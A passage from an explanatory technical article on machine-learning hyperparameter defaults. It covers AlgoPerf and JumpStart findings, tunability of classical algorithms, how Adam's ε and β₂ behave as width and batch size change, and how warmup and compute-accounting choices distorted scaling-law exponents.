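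The team also computed an importance index for each hyperparameter on each workload. It measures how far the values in the best tenth of settings are shifted from those in the whole search, as a fraction of the range. The index is 0 if the best tenth is spread like the whole search, and close to 0.5 if it is bunched at one end of an evenly searched range. The learning rate consistently ranked in the top two, and momentum also ranked high for most of the algorithms.

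An index like this shows that a hyperparameter matters on a workload, but not that it needs a new value on each one. Weerts and colleagues note, about an earlier measure of importance, that if one value is always best and the others are poor, the hyperparameter explains much of the variation in scores but doesn't need to be tuned. The disjoint spans are stronger evidence against a universal learning rate than the index is.

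AdEMAMix supplies an example of a shared setting in use. Kasimbeg and colleagues based one leaderboard entry on the best shared setting from their sweep. It reached the language-modelling target in 27% of the time allowed, as fast as any entry, but it reached only two other targets and came twelfth of 13. (Another AdEMAMix entry came second, with a warmup so long that it effectively ran as plain AdamW.)

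Twelfth place slightly exaggerates the failure. AlgoPerf gives no credit for a near miss, and when the team made every target 10% easier, the same entry rose to second. With a cut-off like this, a default that just misses the target scores the same as one that diverges, although the difference would matter to most users.

### Defaults built from earlier runs

The JumpStart study by Omi and colleagues trains controllers from recorded behaviour. It is larger in one respect, covering 162,864 controllers trained with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. This makes it possible to test whether the same hyperparameters matter from one task to the next.

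For each algorithm and dataset, the team computed the rank correlation between each hyperparameter and the score, and expressed its absolute value as a share of the total. Most algorithms depended mainly on one to three hyperparameters, but these often differed between datasets. For example, the learning rate mattered most overall for ACT, which predicts a short sequence of actions at a time, but the length of that sequence mattered more in a kitchen task, two simulated humanoid tasks and one of the mazes.

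On the Atari games, the learning rate was the most important hyperparameter for every algorithm. On the robot and maze tasks, a different hyperparameter mattered most for five algorithms, such as the number of hidden units or the weight given to distant rewards. A team that has worked on Atari might reasonably tune only the learning rate and leave the rest at their defaults, but on a robot task this could leave the most important hyperparameter untuned.

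Rank correlation detects a steady rise or fall, but it can miss the effect of a hyperparameter whose best value is in the middle of the range. In the one-parameter example with curvature λ, convergence gets faster until η reaches 1/λ and then slows at the same rate. A search spread evenly from 0 to 2/λ would give a correlation of zero, even though η determines how fast the example converges. Omi and colleagues trimmed 10% and then 25% of the runs at the edges of the search, and the leading hyperparameter stayed the same for every algorithm. This makes it unlikely that a few extreme runs produced the rankings, but the correlations could still miss an effect that peaks in the middle of the range.

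Tuning also changed which algorithm looked best. On 49 datasets, Omi and colleagues compared their tuned controllers with versions that used the original papers' code and the recommended or closest available settings. The algorithm BCQ was ahead of IQL with the published settings but behind it after tuning. The ranking of algorithms run at their defaults therefore depends partly on the defaults, and the problem gets worse when one algorithm has had more tuning than the other.

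On the robot and maze tasks, the ranking of the algorithms kept changing after the first 25 to 50 trials, even though most of the improvement came within those trials. Rerunning one setting with new random numbers doesn't replace trying other settings, because the choice of setting caused more variation than the random numbers did in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Among the best quarter of settings, the two caused about the same amount of variation, so anyone who wants a default has many good settings to choose from.

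The team built its new defaults from that observation. For each algorithm, they pooled the best 10% of runs from every training environment and set each numerical hyperparameter to the median of the pool. For hyperparameters with a few named options, they used the most common option. They then tested the defaults on environments they had not used to choose them. This is a fairer test of a default than the retention ratio, which uses the same tasks to choose a setting and to score it.

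The library's defaults achieved 51% of the fully tuned score of 0.93, and the new defaults achieved 75%. These scores are averages that leave out the best and worst quarters of the results, so a default could fail badly in several environments without changing them. Omi and colleagues also report the average shortfall from the recorded behaviour, which counts every environment. It was 0.55 for the library's defaults, 0.41 for the new ones and 0.27 after tuning. The new defaults close half of the gap between the library's defaults and full tuning on this measure too, so the improvement is not limited to the middle half of the results.

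They closed it partly because the library's values were so poor. For each hyperparameter, the team identified the region where good values were concentrated in a held-out environment and checked whether the default fell inside it. The new defaults did so 61% to 83% of the time, depending on the algorithm, compared with 52% to 63% for values drawn at random from the search range and 33% to 63% for the library's defaults. For at least one algorithm, a random draw was therefore more likely than the library's default to fall in a good region.

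If half of the environments do best with a learning rate near 0.001 and the other half with one near 0.1, the median may fall in between, where neither half does well. Weerts and colleagues, who derived defaults for classical algorithms, used the most frequent good value for this reason, though in this example that value would suit only half of the environments. The team that used medians also computed each one separately, and so ignored any way in which the best value of one hyperparameter depends on another.

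Omi and colleagues tested the defaults on individual environments held out from the training data. They used a harder test for a separate tool that recommends algorithms, holding out whole families of environments so that no version of the same maze or robot remained in the training data. The 0.70 is therefore good evidence about how the defaults would do on another environment from the same collection, but they could easily do worse on less closely related tasks.

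### Small average gains in classical machine learning

Studies of older algorithms on tabular data give less cause for concern. Probst and colleagues define an algorithm's tunability on a dataset as its expected error with the default minus its expected error with the best setting for that dataset. Averaged over datasets, this is the same comparison as sensitivity, except that it can use any default, including the software package's own.

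They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the average gain from tuning on their 38 datasets, first over the package's defaults and then over defaults they derived from other datasets.

| Algorithm | Gain over package defaults | Gain over derived defaults |
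|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.069 | 0.037 |
| Support vector machine | 0.056 | 0.048 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.043 | 0.017 |
| Decision tree | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| Random forest | 0.010 | 0.007 |

Tuning a random forest, which averages many decision trees, raises AUC by about 0.01, so many users would reasonably skip it. For nearest neighbours, a better default achieves most of the gain from tuning. For the support vector machine, the derived default achieves only about a seventh of the gain, because good settings differ too much between datasets for one compromise to help much.

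Some of the package defaults were outside the range where the best values usually fell. For nearest neighbours, the package uses 7 neighbours by default, but the best number on 90% of the datasets was between about 10 and 30. The derived default was 30, the largest number the search allowed, so a higher value might have been better.

Averages this small can hide large failures. Probst and colleagues found that every algorithm had some datasets on which tuning mattered far more than usual. For the elastic net, a linear model with a penalty on its parameters, the gain on one dataset was 0.5, enough to go from guessing to a perfect ranking. That dataset adds only 0.013 to the mean over 38 datasets. A user with a similar dataset would get a useless model from the default and could not have predicted this from the average.

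The figures are also based on predicted performance. The team fitted a model to a large database of earlier runs to predict how untried settings would perform. This let them search 100,000 settings per dataset, but any error in the predictions carries over into the gains.

Weerts and colleagues fixed one hyperparameter at its default and tuned all the others, whereas Probst and colleagues tuned one and left the others at their defaults. Weerts and colleagues call the increase in error from fixing a hyperparameter its tuning risk. This measure suits a practitioner who already plans to run a search and wants to know which hyperparameters to leave out.

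The study covered random forests and support vector machines. For most hyperparameters, the default did no worse than tuning, by a test that allowed the median error to rise by up to 1% of its value. The exceptions were the two main settings of the support vector machine, γ and the penalty C, and the number of features a random forest considers at each split, when its default was the one the researchers had derived.

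With γ fixed at 0.006 on every dataset, the error was on average 46% higher than with tuning. With scikit-learn's default at the time, 1 divided by the number of features, it was 5% higher. The team had already rescaled all the inputs, so differences in units don't explain the gap. A default written as a formula can adjust to a known difference between datasets, in this case the number of features, and here that removed most of the extra error.

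The test used medians, which a few very bad results barely affect. scikit-learn's rule for the number of features in a random forest passed, even though its error was 3% higher on average. The rule did as well as tuning on most datasets and much worse on a few.

The short search also helps explain why the defaults did well. For several hyperparameters the tuning risk was negative, meaning that the fixed default beat tuning. With unlimited trials this shouldn't happen, because the search would eventually try the default value too. The team stopped at 100 trials and concluded that this was too few for some of the searches to find the best settings. With only 100 trials, it is better to tune just the hyperparameters that matter, though the others may still have values better than their defaults.

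These results conflict less than they seem to with those from reinforcement learning and neural networks, because the scales and the tasks differ. An AUC gain of 0.05, from 0.90 to 0.95, halves the distance to a perfect ranking, while AlgoPerf magnifies differences by scoring a slow run as zero. Probst and colleagues used only two-class problems. Weerts and colleagues left out 14 of the 73 datasets in their benchmark, nearly all because training took too long, and they warn that their conclusions might not hold for data very different from what remained. Within a fairly uniform collection of small tables, a good default for a random forest will probably carry over to the next table, but the support vector machine results show that this depends on the algorithm.

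If defaults are good compromises, they might at least be good places to start a search. Villagrán Prieto and Garrido-Merchán tested this for Bayesian optimization, a search method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting. They compared searches started at or near the library's defaults with searches started at random points, using three search libraries, three kinds of model and five datasets.

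Starting the search from the defaults did not significantly improve the final setting or shorten the time taken to find it. A search that began at the default itself found a better final setting than one with a random start in 11 comparisons and a worse one in 17, with 20 ties. A search that began from several points scattered around the default did better in 10 comparisons and worse in 12, with 26 ties.

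The test could easily have missed a modest benefit. With 22 untied comparisons, one side needs 16 wins for a significant result. If starting near the defaults won 60% of the time, an experiment of this size would detect the benefit only about one time in six. The team had also cut every dataset to at most 1,000 rows, which may have changed how much the settings mattered.

The results on one dataset, for recognizing characters in images, explain the pattern better than the win counts do. The more tightly the starting points clustered around the defaults, the better the early trials scored, but the difference had disappeared by the later trials. The defaults were decent settings, but knowing how they performed did little to help the search find better ones. Only the early advantage matters to someone who can do a single training run, while over 30 runs the starting point made no measurable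 difference.

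## Adam's constants when batch size or gradient size changes

Adam is the usual optimizer for large neural networks. People often tune its learning rate but leave its other three constants, β₁, β₂ and ε, at their defaults. The default ε causes trouble when gradients become very small, and the default β₂ causes trouble when the batch size changes.

### How Adam takes a step

Kingma and Ba introduced Adam in 2014. For every parameter it keeps two running averages, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

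mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

The average m smooths out the noise between batches, and √v measures the typical size of the gradient. The parameter θ then moves by the learning rate η times their ratio, with ε in the denominator to prevent division by zero:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · mₜ / (√vₜ + ε)

Both averages start at zero, which distorts the early steps. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, a first gradient g gives m = 0.1g and √v ≈ 0.032|g|, so without correction the first step would be about three times too long. At step t, Adam corrects for this by dividing m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ, and the correction fades as t grows. AdamW, a common variant, also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, separately from this update.

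If we ignore ε and the gradient is steady, m equals g and √v equals |g|, so the parameter moves by exactly η, whether g is 1,000 or 0.001. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the parameter hardly moves. The gradient's size therefore cancels out, and the length of a step depends on how consistent the gradient is. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 would make the steps of gradient descent 1,000 times longer but leave Adam's unchanged.

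Adam's published defaults are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) reports that Kingma and Ba based the two betas on a grid search. Popular libraries such as PyTorch still use those betas. Kingma and Ba recommended the values only as a "good choice for the tested machine learning problems", as quoted in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Large language model training has since moved to β₂ = 0.95, usually with β₁ still at 0.9.

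No single value of ε or β₂ suits every regime. Adam adds ε to √v, so ε has the units of a gradient, and whether it is small depends on the size of the model's gradients. β₂ is the fraction of the old average of squared gradients that is kept at each step, so its effect depends on how much data a step covers, just as the effect of a 5% interest rate depends on whether it applies per month or per year.

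### When gradients shrink to the size of ε

With ε included, a steady positive gradient g gives a step of η · g/(g + ε). The table shows this step as a share of η, for the default ε and a much smaller one.

| Gradient g | Step with ε = 10⁻⁸ | Step with ε = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 | 1.00 |

For a noisy gradient, the same formula with √v in place of g gives the factor by which ε shortens the step. When gradients are far smaller than ε, the step is roughly (η/ε)·m. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with momentum, and its step again scales with the size of the gradient.

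Raising the learning rate doesn't fix this if layers have gradients of different sizes. Suppose one layer has gradients of 10⁻⁶ and another has gradients of 10⁻⁹. Multiplying η by 11 restores full steps in the second layer but also makes the first layer's steps 11 times longer.

The effect of ε also depends on whether it is inside the square root. Cattaneo and Shigida put it inside, as √(v + ε), where it has the units of a squared gradient, so the value 10⁻⁸ starts to shorten steps when gradients fall to about 10⁻⁴. At g = 10⁻⁶ the step is 1% of η, compared with 99% when ε is outside the root. Someone who copies the default from one implementation to another should check which form each uses.

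Gradients near 10⁻⁸ occur in practice. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tracked the typical size of the gradient in language models of many sizes, trained at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. It fell as the models grew and as the learning rate rose, and in the largest models at the highest learning rates it was close to ε. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes this as happening at about 1.2 billion parameters.

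Wortsman and colleagues then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters (4.6 billion according to Everett and colleagues) at a learning rate of 0.3. With the default ε, the updates shrank when the gradients fell to 10⁻⁸. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss and limited the fall in the gradients. Raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the loss diverge. The formula above doesn't explain this, because on its own it predicts slow learning. The loss may have diverged because layers with larger gradients kept moving while the others stalled.

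The team attributes the small gradients to layer normalization, which rescales its input to a standard size. If the input to the last normalization doubles, the output stays the same, so a small change to the input has half as much effect and the gradient halves. In larger networks and at higher learning rates, this input can grow during training, which shrinks the gradient in every earlier layer.

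This experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, since the team measured the gradients and updates as well as the loss. It is weaker evidence that the problem affects ordinary training runs, because the experiment used one model at the highest learning rate in the search, and the team found the problem most apparent in larger models at higher rates.

### Width, batch size and a natural test of ε

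Everett and colleagues studied how gradients shrink with width, the number of units in each layer. The rate depends on the parameterization, a rule for how the starting weights, any fixed multipliers and the learning rates change with width. They compared the standard, NTK, muP and mean-field parameterizations. Suppose the hidden-layer gradient is 10⁻⁷ at a width of 1,024, so that ε = 10⁻⁸ shortens steps by only 9%. At 16,384, the largest width they studied, the theoretical rates for the start of training give the following results:

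| Parameterization | Gradient at width n | Gradient at width 16,384 | Step as a share of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | proportional to 1/√n | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 |
| NTK, muP | proportional to 1/n | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.38 |
| Mean-field | proportional to 1/n¹·⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.14 |

Someone who tests ε on the small model would see almost no effect in any of the four cases, but the large mean-field model would take steps about a seventh of the intended length.

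Two pairs of these parameterizations allow a clean test of ε's effect. Standard and NTK are two ways of writing the same network. Where the standard form has a weight W, NTK has W′/√n, with W′ larger than W by a factor of √n. The outputs are identical, but the gradient with respect to W′ is smaller by a factor of √n. Without ε, and with the learning rate adjusted to match, Adam would train both forms identically in exact arithmetic. The same is true of muP and mean-field.

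With default values of ε, the constant meant to prevent division by zero, Everett and colleagues found clear gaps in performance within these pairs. When they corrected ε, the gaps nearly closed. This is strong evidence that ε was responsible, because in theory little else could make two versions of the same network perform differently. They suggest that standard and muP may be more popular than their equivalents partly because of ε.

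Batch size also changes the effect of ε, because training code usually averages the gradient over the batch. If the gradients of individual examples are mostly independent noise, averaging B of them divides their typical size by √B. A batch of 131,072 divides it by 362, so per-example gradients of 10⁻⁶ average to about 2.8 × 10⁻⁹, and the default ε of 10⁻⁸ cuts steps to 22% of the length they would have without ε.

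Researchers have also lowered Adam's ε when training large sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's internal activity into simpler features. With batches of 131,072 tokens (words or pieces of words) and very small average gradients, they used ε = 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many experiments and smaller values in some of the largest. Once ε was small enough, tuning it further helped little.

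### Smaller, scaled or no ε

The simplest remedy is a smaller ε, such as 10⁻¹⁵, but ε can't be too small because it also protects against rounding. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the square of a gradient of 10⁻²³ rounds to zero. Then √v is zero while m is still 10⁻²³. The resulting step is a harmless 10⁻⁸ times η with ε = 10⁻¹⁵, but ten million times η with ε = 10⁻³⁰. Everett and colleagues found that too small an ε made training unstable, and they suspect a numerical cause of this kind.

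A second approach scales ε with the gradient in each layer. If theory says that a layer's gradient falls as n⁻ᵍ, where g is now an exponent, the rule is

ε for the layer = base ε · (n/1,024)⁻ᵍ.

In the mean-field example, ε and the gradient both shrink by a factor of 64 as width grows from 1,024 to 16,384, so ε shortens steps by the same proportion at both widths. The builder still has to find the base value of ε, but can do so on a small model.

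Adam-atan2, which Everett and colleagues proposed, removes ε by changing one line of code. It replaces the division with atan2(m, √v), which returns the angle whose tangent is m/√v. This angle is almost equal to the ratio when the ratio is small, and it never exceeds π/2. The function is defined even when both inputs are zero, and multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change the result. A steady gradient of any size gives a step of π/4 times η, or about 0.79η, compared with about η in Adam, so the learning rate has a slightly different meaning.

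Everett and colleagues tested all three remedies on models with up to 26.8 billion parameters. Compared with ε = 10⁻⁹, each remedy improved mean-field models substantially and NTK models modestly, and the gains grew with model size. None made a difference to standard or muP models.

That last result doesn't show that the usual default of 10⁻⁸ is safe, because the baseline was already 10⁻⁹. It also doesn't contradict Wortsman and colleagues, who saw a benefit from a smaller constant in a standard model but started from 10⁻⁸ and used an extreme learning rate. Everett and colleagues think 10⁻⁸ is probably acceptable for standard models with up to a billion parameters, though 10⁻¹² or 10⁻¹⁵ may be better. For larger models or other parameterizations, they recommend a smaller constant or one of the other remedies.

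Depth can shrink gradients too. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied networks in which each block adds its output to a running total. Their method, CompleteP, divides each block's output by the ratio of the network's depth to that of a small base model, which also shrinks the gradients inside the block. They therefore divide ε inside the blocks by the growth in width times the growth in depth. Going from width 256 and 2 layers to width 4,096 and 64 layers divides ε by 16 × 32 = 512. For the layers that convert words to numbers and back, they divide ε only by the growth in width, which is 16.

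Such rules are also easy to get wrong. The team's first published version had the wrong rule for those outer layers, and the official code also had mistakes, until other researchers noticed. The same team found that in practice a "small enough" ε gives consistent training across widths and depths, and used 10⁻¹⁶ in its own experiments. A small constant also did as well as scaling by layer in Everett and colleagues' comparison, so it is probably the better choice for most people. They can check whether ε is small enough by comparing it with √v during a run.

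### The half-life of β₂

β₂ determines how long a past gradient continues to influence v. Its weight falls by a factor of β₂ at each step, so after n steps it has fallen by β₂ⁿ. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, describe this with a half-life, the time until the weight has halved. Setting β₂ⁿ = 1/2 gives

n = ln(1/2) / ln β₂.

For β₂ = 0.95, the half-life of Adam's second-moment average is 13.5 steps. If each step uses 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 524,288 tokens in total, the half-life is 7.1 million tokens.

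Now suppose someone trains the same model on a single small machine, one sequence at a time. With β₂ still at 0.95, the half-life is still 13.5 steps, but these now contain only about 14,000 tokens. Adam would be estimating the typical size of the gradient from a few dozen single sequences, so the estimate would be very noisy. To keep a half-life of 7.1 million tokens, β₂ has to satisfy β₂⁵¹² = 0.95, which gives 0.9999. The general rule for moving from batch size B to B* is

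new β₂ = (old β₂) raised to the power B*/B.

The numbers 0.95 and 0.9999 look close, but the second gives a memory 512 times longer in steps.

Marek and colleagues derived the rule from a search on a language model with 30 million parameters. They trained it on 600 million tokens at seven batch sizes from 1 to 4,096, tuning the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ together at each. The usual β₁ = 0.9 worked well at every batch size, but no single value of β₂ did, and small batches needed a much larger one. Choosing β₂ to keep its half-life fixed in tokens worked well across batch sizes.

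With β₂ set this way, small batches were also the easiest to tune. At batch size 1, the loss stayed close to its best across all the learning rates and betas tested, whereas at large batch sizes it rose sharply as these moved away from their best values. This is consistent with the failure of a fixed β₂, because the test varied the half-life around its best value, while keeping β₂ = 0.95 when moving from batch size 512 to 1 divides the half-life by 512.

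The half-life rule also explains an earlier result. Xiao (2024) reported that language models trained with Adam do badly when batches are too small or too large, but that experiment varied only the learning rate and kept β₁ and β₂ at 0.9 and 0.95. Marek and colleagues reproduced the result with a 19-million-parameter model, in which batches of 16 and 32 did worse than batches of 128 and 256. When they applied the half-life rule with no further tuning, the small batches did as well as the larger ones, so the small batches had done worse because of a default chosen for larger ones.

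The evidence for larger models is thinner. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Marek and colleagues compared only batch sizes 1 and 512. At batch size 1, Adam did better with a fixed half-life than with a fixed β₂, which directly supports the rule. It also beat the batch-512 baseline, but that baseline used settings published for GPT-3 because tuning it would have taken too much compute. For a 124-million-parameter model, where the team could tune each version's learning rate, batch size 1 only matched the baseline. Some of its advantage on the larger model may therefore be due to the baseline being untuned.

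Few people would choose to train at batch size 1, since processors work inefficiently on so little data. Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully busy. That could be a few thousand tokens on one device and many millions on a large cluster, so the same code with the same β₂ can have half-lives, measured in tokens, that differ by a factor of 1,000.

### Why a short memory can make Adam diverge

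A short memory can do more harm than slowing training, as the simplest case of a construction by Zhang and colleagues shows. A dataset has three batches, whose gradients at a positive parameter value x are 3x, −x and −x. The average gradient is x/3, so gradient descent moves x down towards the minimum at zero.

If β₁ = β₂ = 0, Adam keeps no average of past gradients. It divides each gradient by its own size, so every step has length η. One batch in three moves x towards zero and the other two move it away, so x grows without limit. If β₂ is instead close to 1, √v settles near the root mean square of the gradients over all three batches, √((9 + 1 + 1)/3)·x ≈ 1.9x. The three steps are then about −1.57η, +0.52η and +0.52η, which together move x about 0.52η towards the minimum. The large gradient now produces a larger step because v changes too slowly to cancel the difference in size.

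When a dataset of fixed size is split into more, smaller batches, the rare large gradient appears less often, so v needs to average over more steps. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. When a dataset is split into n batches, Adam converges, at least to the neighbourhood of a point where the gradient is zero, if β₁ < √β₂ and β₂ is above a threshold that rises with n. They also prove that, for certain problems, Adam diverges in a region of small β₁ and β₂ that expands with n.

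In 2018, Reddi and colleagues proved that for any β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, including the defaults, there is a problem on which Adam fails to converge to the solution. The result helps explain why Adam nevertheless continued to work. Once the betas are fixed, someone can always construct a problem with enough batches to make Adam fail, so no default can be safe on every problem. But for any given problem in the class that Zhang and colleagues study, some β₂ below 1 is large enough to be safe.

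The theorem is much less useful for choosing a value of β₂. Its threshold has the form 1 − c/n⁵ for large n, so halving the batch size, which doubles n, would divide the permitted gap between β₂ and 1 by 32. The half-life rule only halves that gap. Zhang and colleagues describe their condition as sufficient and do not claim that the power of n is tight. Their bound on convergence speed also contains the factor 1/(1 − β₂), which is 20 at β₂ = 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999. A larger β₂ is therefore not always better, and they cite language models that trained well at 0.95 and did worse at 0.999.

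Zhang and colleagues also reproduce the best β₂ at each batch size for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. The last column below shows the β₂ given by the half-life rule, starting from 0.95 at a batch size of 2,048.

| Batch size | Best β₂ | β₂ from the half-life rule |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 256 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.987 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.975 |
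| 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 8,192 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 16,384 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

The rule does quite well for smaller batches, given that the best values seem to come from a coarse list. For larger batches, the β₂ it gives keeps falling while the best value stays at 0.95. The search may not have included anything lower, so this doesn't prove that the rule fails there. But at a batch size of 16,384 the rule gives √β₂ = 0.81, which is below the usual β₁ of 0.9 and so doesn't meet the condition for convergence. Marek and colleagues report that a fixed half-life works when scaling up as well as down, though their largest batch was 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens. Marin, an open project for training language models, has adopted the rule. Anyone who uses it when increasing the batch size should probably set a floor for β₂.

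### When a smaller β₂ is preferable

Besides convergence, another reason to adjust the betas is their effect on sharpness, the amount by which the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Cattaneo and Shigida study this effect. Flatter solutions often do better on new data, though the evidence is mixed, and they may degrade less when a developer fine-tunes the model or stores its parameters at lower precision.

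In their analysis, Adam behaves approximately as if the loss contained an extra term that rewards or penalizes sharpness. Without noise between batches, the coefficient of this term is

β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂),

where a negative value pushes training towards sharper solutions. With β₁ = 0.9, it is 0 at β₂ = 0.9, −10 at 0.95 and −990 at 0.999. Noise adds another contribution, which favours flat solutions more strongly as β₂ increases. Its strength is proportional to the noise scale divided by the batch size. The noise scale is the total variance of the gradients of single examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

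The two contributions balance at a batch size of about twice the noise scale. At much smaller batch sizes, a larger β₂ favours flatter solutions, and the old defaults of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 are reasonable. At much larger batch sizes, the effect reverses, and Cattaneo and Shigida suggest setting both betas to the same value, such as 0.9.

They tested this on a small model trained repeatedly on the same text until it overfitted. With small batches, a larger β₂ mostly improved results on held-out text, and the trend gradually reversed as batches grew. A 280-million-parameter model that saw each batch only once showed a similar reversal in sharpness, at one learning rate and two batch sizes. These results support the direction of the effect fairly well, but the exact batch size at which it reverses is not well supported, because the derivation replaces the noise level of each parameter with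 a single average and drops terms that may matter for very small batches.

The noise scale can also change during training. Suppose it starts at 1,000 and the batch size is 4,096, above the crossing point of 2,000. If the average gradient later halves in length while the noise stays the same, the noise scale rises to 4,000 and the crossing point to 8,000. The same batch size is now below the crossing point, so by this analysis a larger β₂ is better than at the start.

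## Settings tuned on small or short training runs

The developer of a very large model can often afford to train it only once, so tuning it directly is impossible. The developer instead tries many settings on a small model, called a proxy, and trains the large one with the settings that worked best. *σTransfer* (2026) describes an early example in which Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for a language model with 6.7 billion. The search cost about 7% as much as one run of the large model.

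A setting tuned on the proxy suits the large model if both models reach their lowest loss at the same value, even though the proxy's loss will be higher. If the best learning rate halves whenever the width doubles, a rate tuned at width 256 is 16 times too high at width 4,096. A developer who knows the pattern can still use the proxy, either by extrapolating from several small models or by rewriting the setting so that its best value stops changing. For example, writing the warmup as a share of the run instead of a number of steps keeps it in proportion when the run gets longer.

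### A fixed warmup and a misleading scaling law

Most large runs begin with a warmup, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. A decay schedule then lowers it, often along half a cosine curve. A warmup or decay length that suits one run may not suit another.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used small runs to predict how to spend larger budgets. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a given budget a larger model gets fewer tokens. They found that the best N grows as C⁰·⁸⁸, a result that influenced the size of GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues later got an exponent of about 0.5, so parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. Their model Chinchilla outperformed larger models trained with similar budgets.

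*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the first result and then corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs on models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives the resulting exponents on the RefinedWeb dataset and what each implies for someone with 100 times more compute.

| Stage | Exponent | Growth in parameters | Growth in tokens |
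|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 47× | 2.1× |
| Output layer's cost included | 0.706 | 26× | 3.9× |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.602 | 16× | 6.3× |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 14× | 7.2× |
| Batch size, learning rate and β₂ tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 10× | 10× |

Only the first correction changes the recorded compute of each run without changing the run itself. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the compute used by the output layer, which understated the total by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. This correction accounts for 0.129 of the total fall of 0.338, or 38%, and the settings account for the rest. With compute counted correctly but the settings still wrong, a developer with 100 times more compute would have built a model about 2.6 times too large.

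Every model had a warmup of 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, roughly what Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, any model with fewer than about 79 million parameters would finish training before its warmup ended. A 5-million-parameter model would stop after 191 steps, with the learning rate at 6% of its peak. Small models could do well only by training on more tokens than recommended, so the measured best size was too small at small budgets. This effect disappeared at larger budgets, so the measured best size grew too quickly with budget and the fitted exponent was too large. Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with one whose length in tokens equals the number of parameters.

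Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the decay schedule instead. Kaplan's schedule reached zero at 131 billion tokens, but none of the best runs in the reproduction lasted longer than 10 billion, by which point the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5%. Matching the decay to each run's length lowered the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571. The last row of the table uses no decay and still agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues. Decay lowered the loss, and by more at larger budgets, but had little effect on which model size was best.

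The batch size was a bigger problem. At 524,288 tokens per step, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed this and published an adjusted exponent of 0.73. Porian and colleagues tuned batch size and learning rate on models with up to 108 million parameters and extrapolated the trends to larger models. They also raised β₂ for small batches.

These faults would have been hard to spot from the largest runs, because shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer made little difference at larger budgets. At small budgets, each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats per token, a large improvement. The faults would also have been hard to spot from the quality of the fit, since the misleading power law explained 99.9% of the variation in the best model size (on a logarithmic scale), slightly more than the corrected one.

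Porian and colleagues' explanation seems solid for budgets like Kaplan's, though their experiments were much smaller than Hoffmann's. They tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, which might favour the answer Hoffmann and colleagues had reached, but their own analysis suggests that the effect is small. The same settings gave an exponent of 0.518 on a second dataset, where they had done no tuning. They also trained a 901-million-parameter model on a larger budget, and its loss matched the predicted curve.

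### A warmup longer than every run

The AdEMAMix entry that came second in the AlgoPerf benchmark had a warmup so long that it almost switched off the optimizer's distinctive feature, its slow average of past gradients. The weight α sets how much this average counts, and the coefficient β₃ sets how far back it reaches. Both start at values that make AdEMAMix behave like AdamW and move to their final values over this warmup.

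The entry set this warmup to 500,000 steps. The benchmark's workloads last 8,000 to 113,000 steps, according to Kasimbeg and colleagues, so α would have risen at most 1.6% of the way to its final value on the shortest and 23% on the longest. β₃ also stayed close to β₁, the constant of Adam's usual, faster average. The two averages were therefore nearly the same, and adding one to the other only made AdamW's steps slightly longer.

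The entry that came twelfth set the warmup to 60% of each workload's length, so the slow average did take effect. The two entries also differed in other settings, so their ranks don't show whether the slow average helps. But someone who read only the leaderboard would have credited AdEMAMix with second place. Logging α and β₃ at the end of a run would have revealed the problem.

### Why the learning rate should change with width

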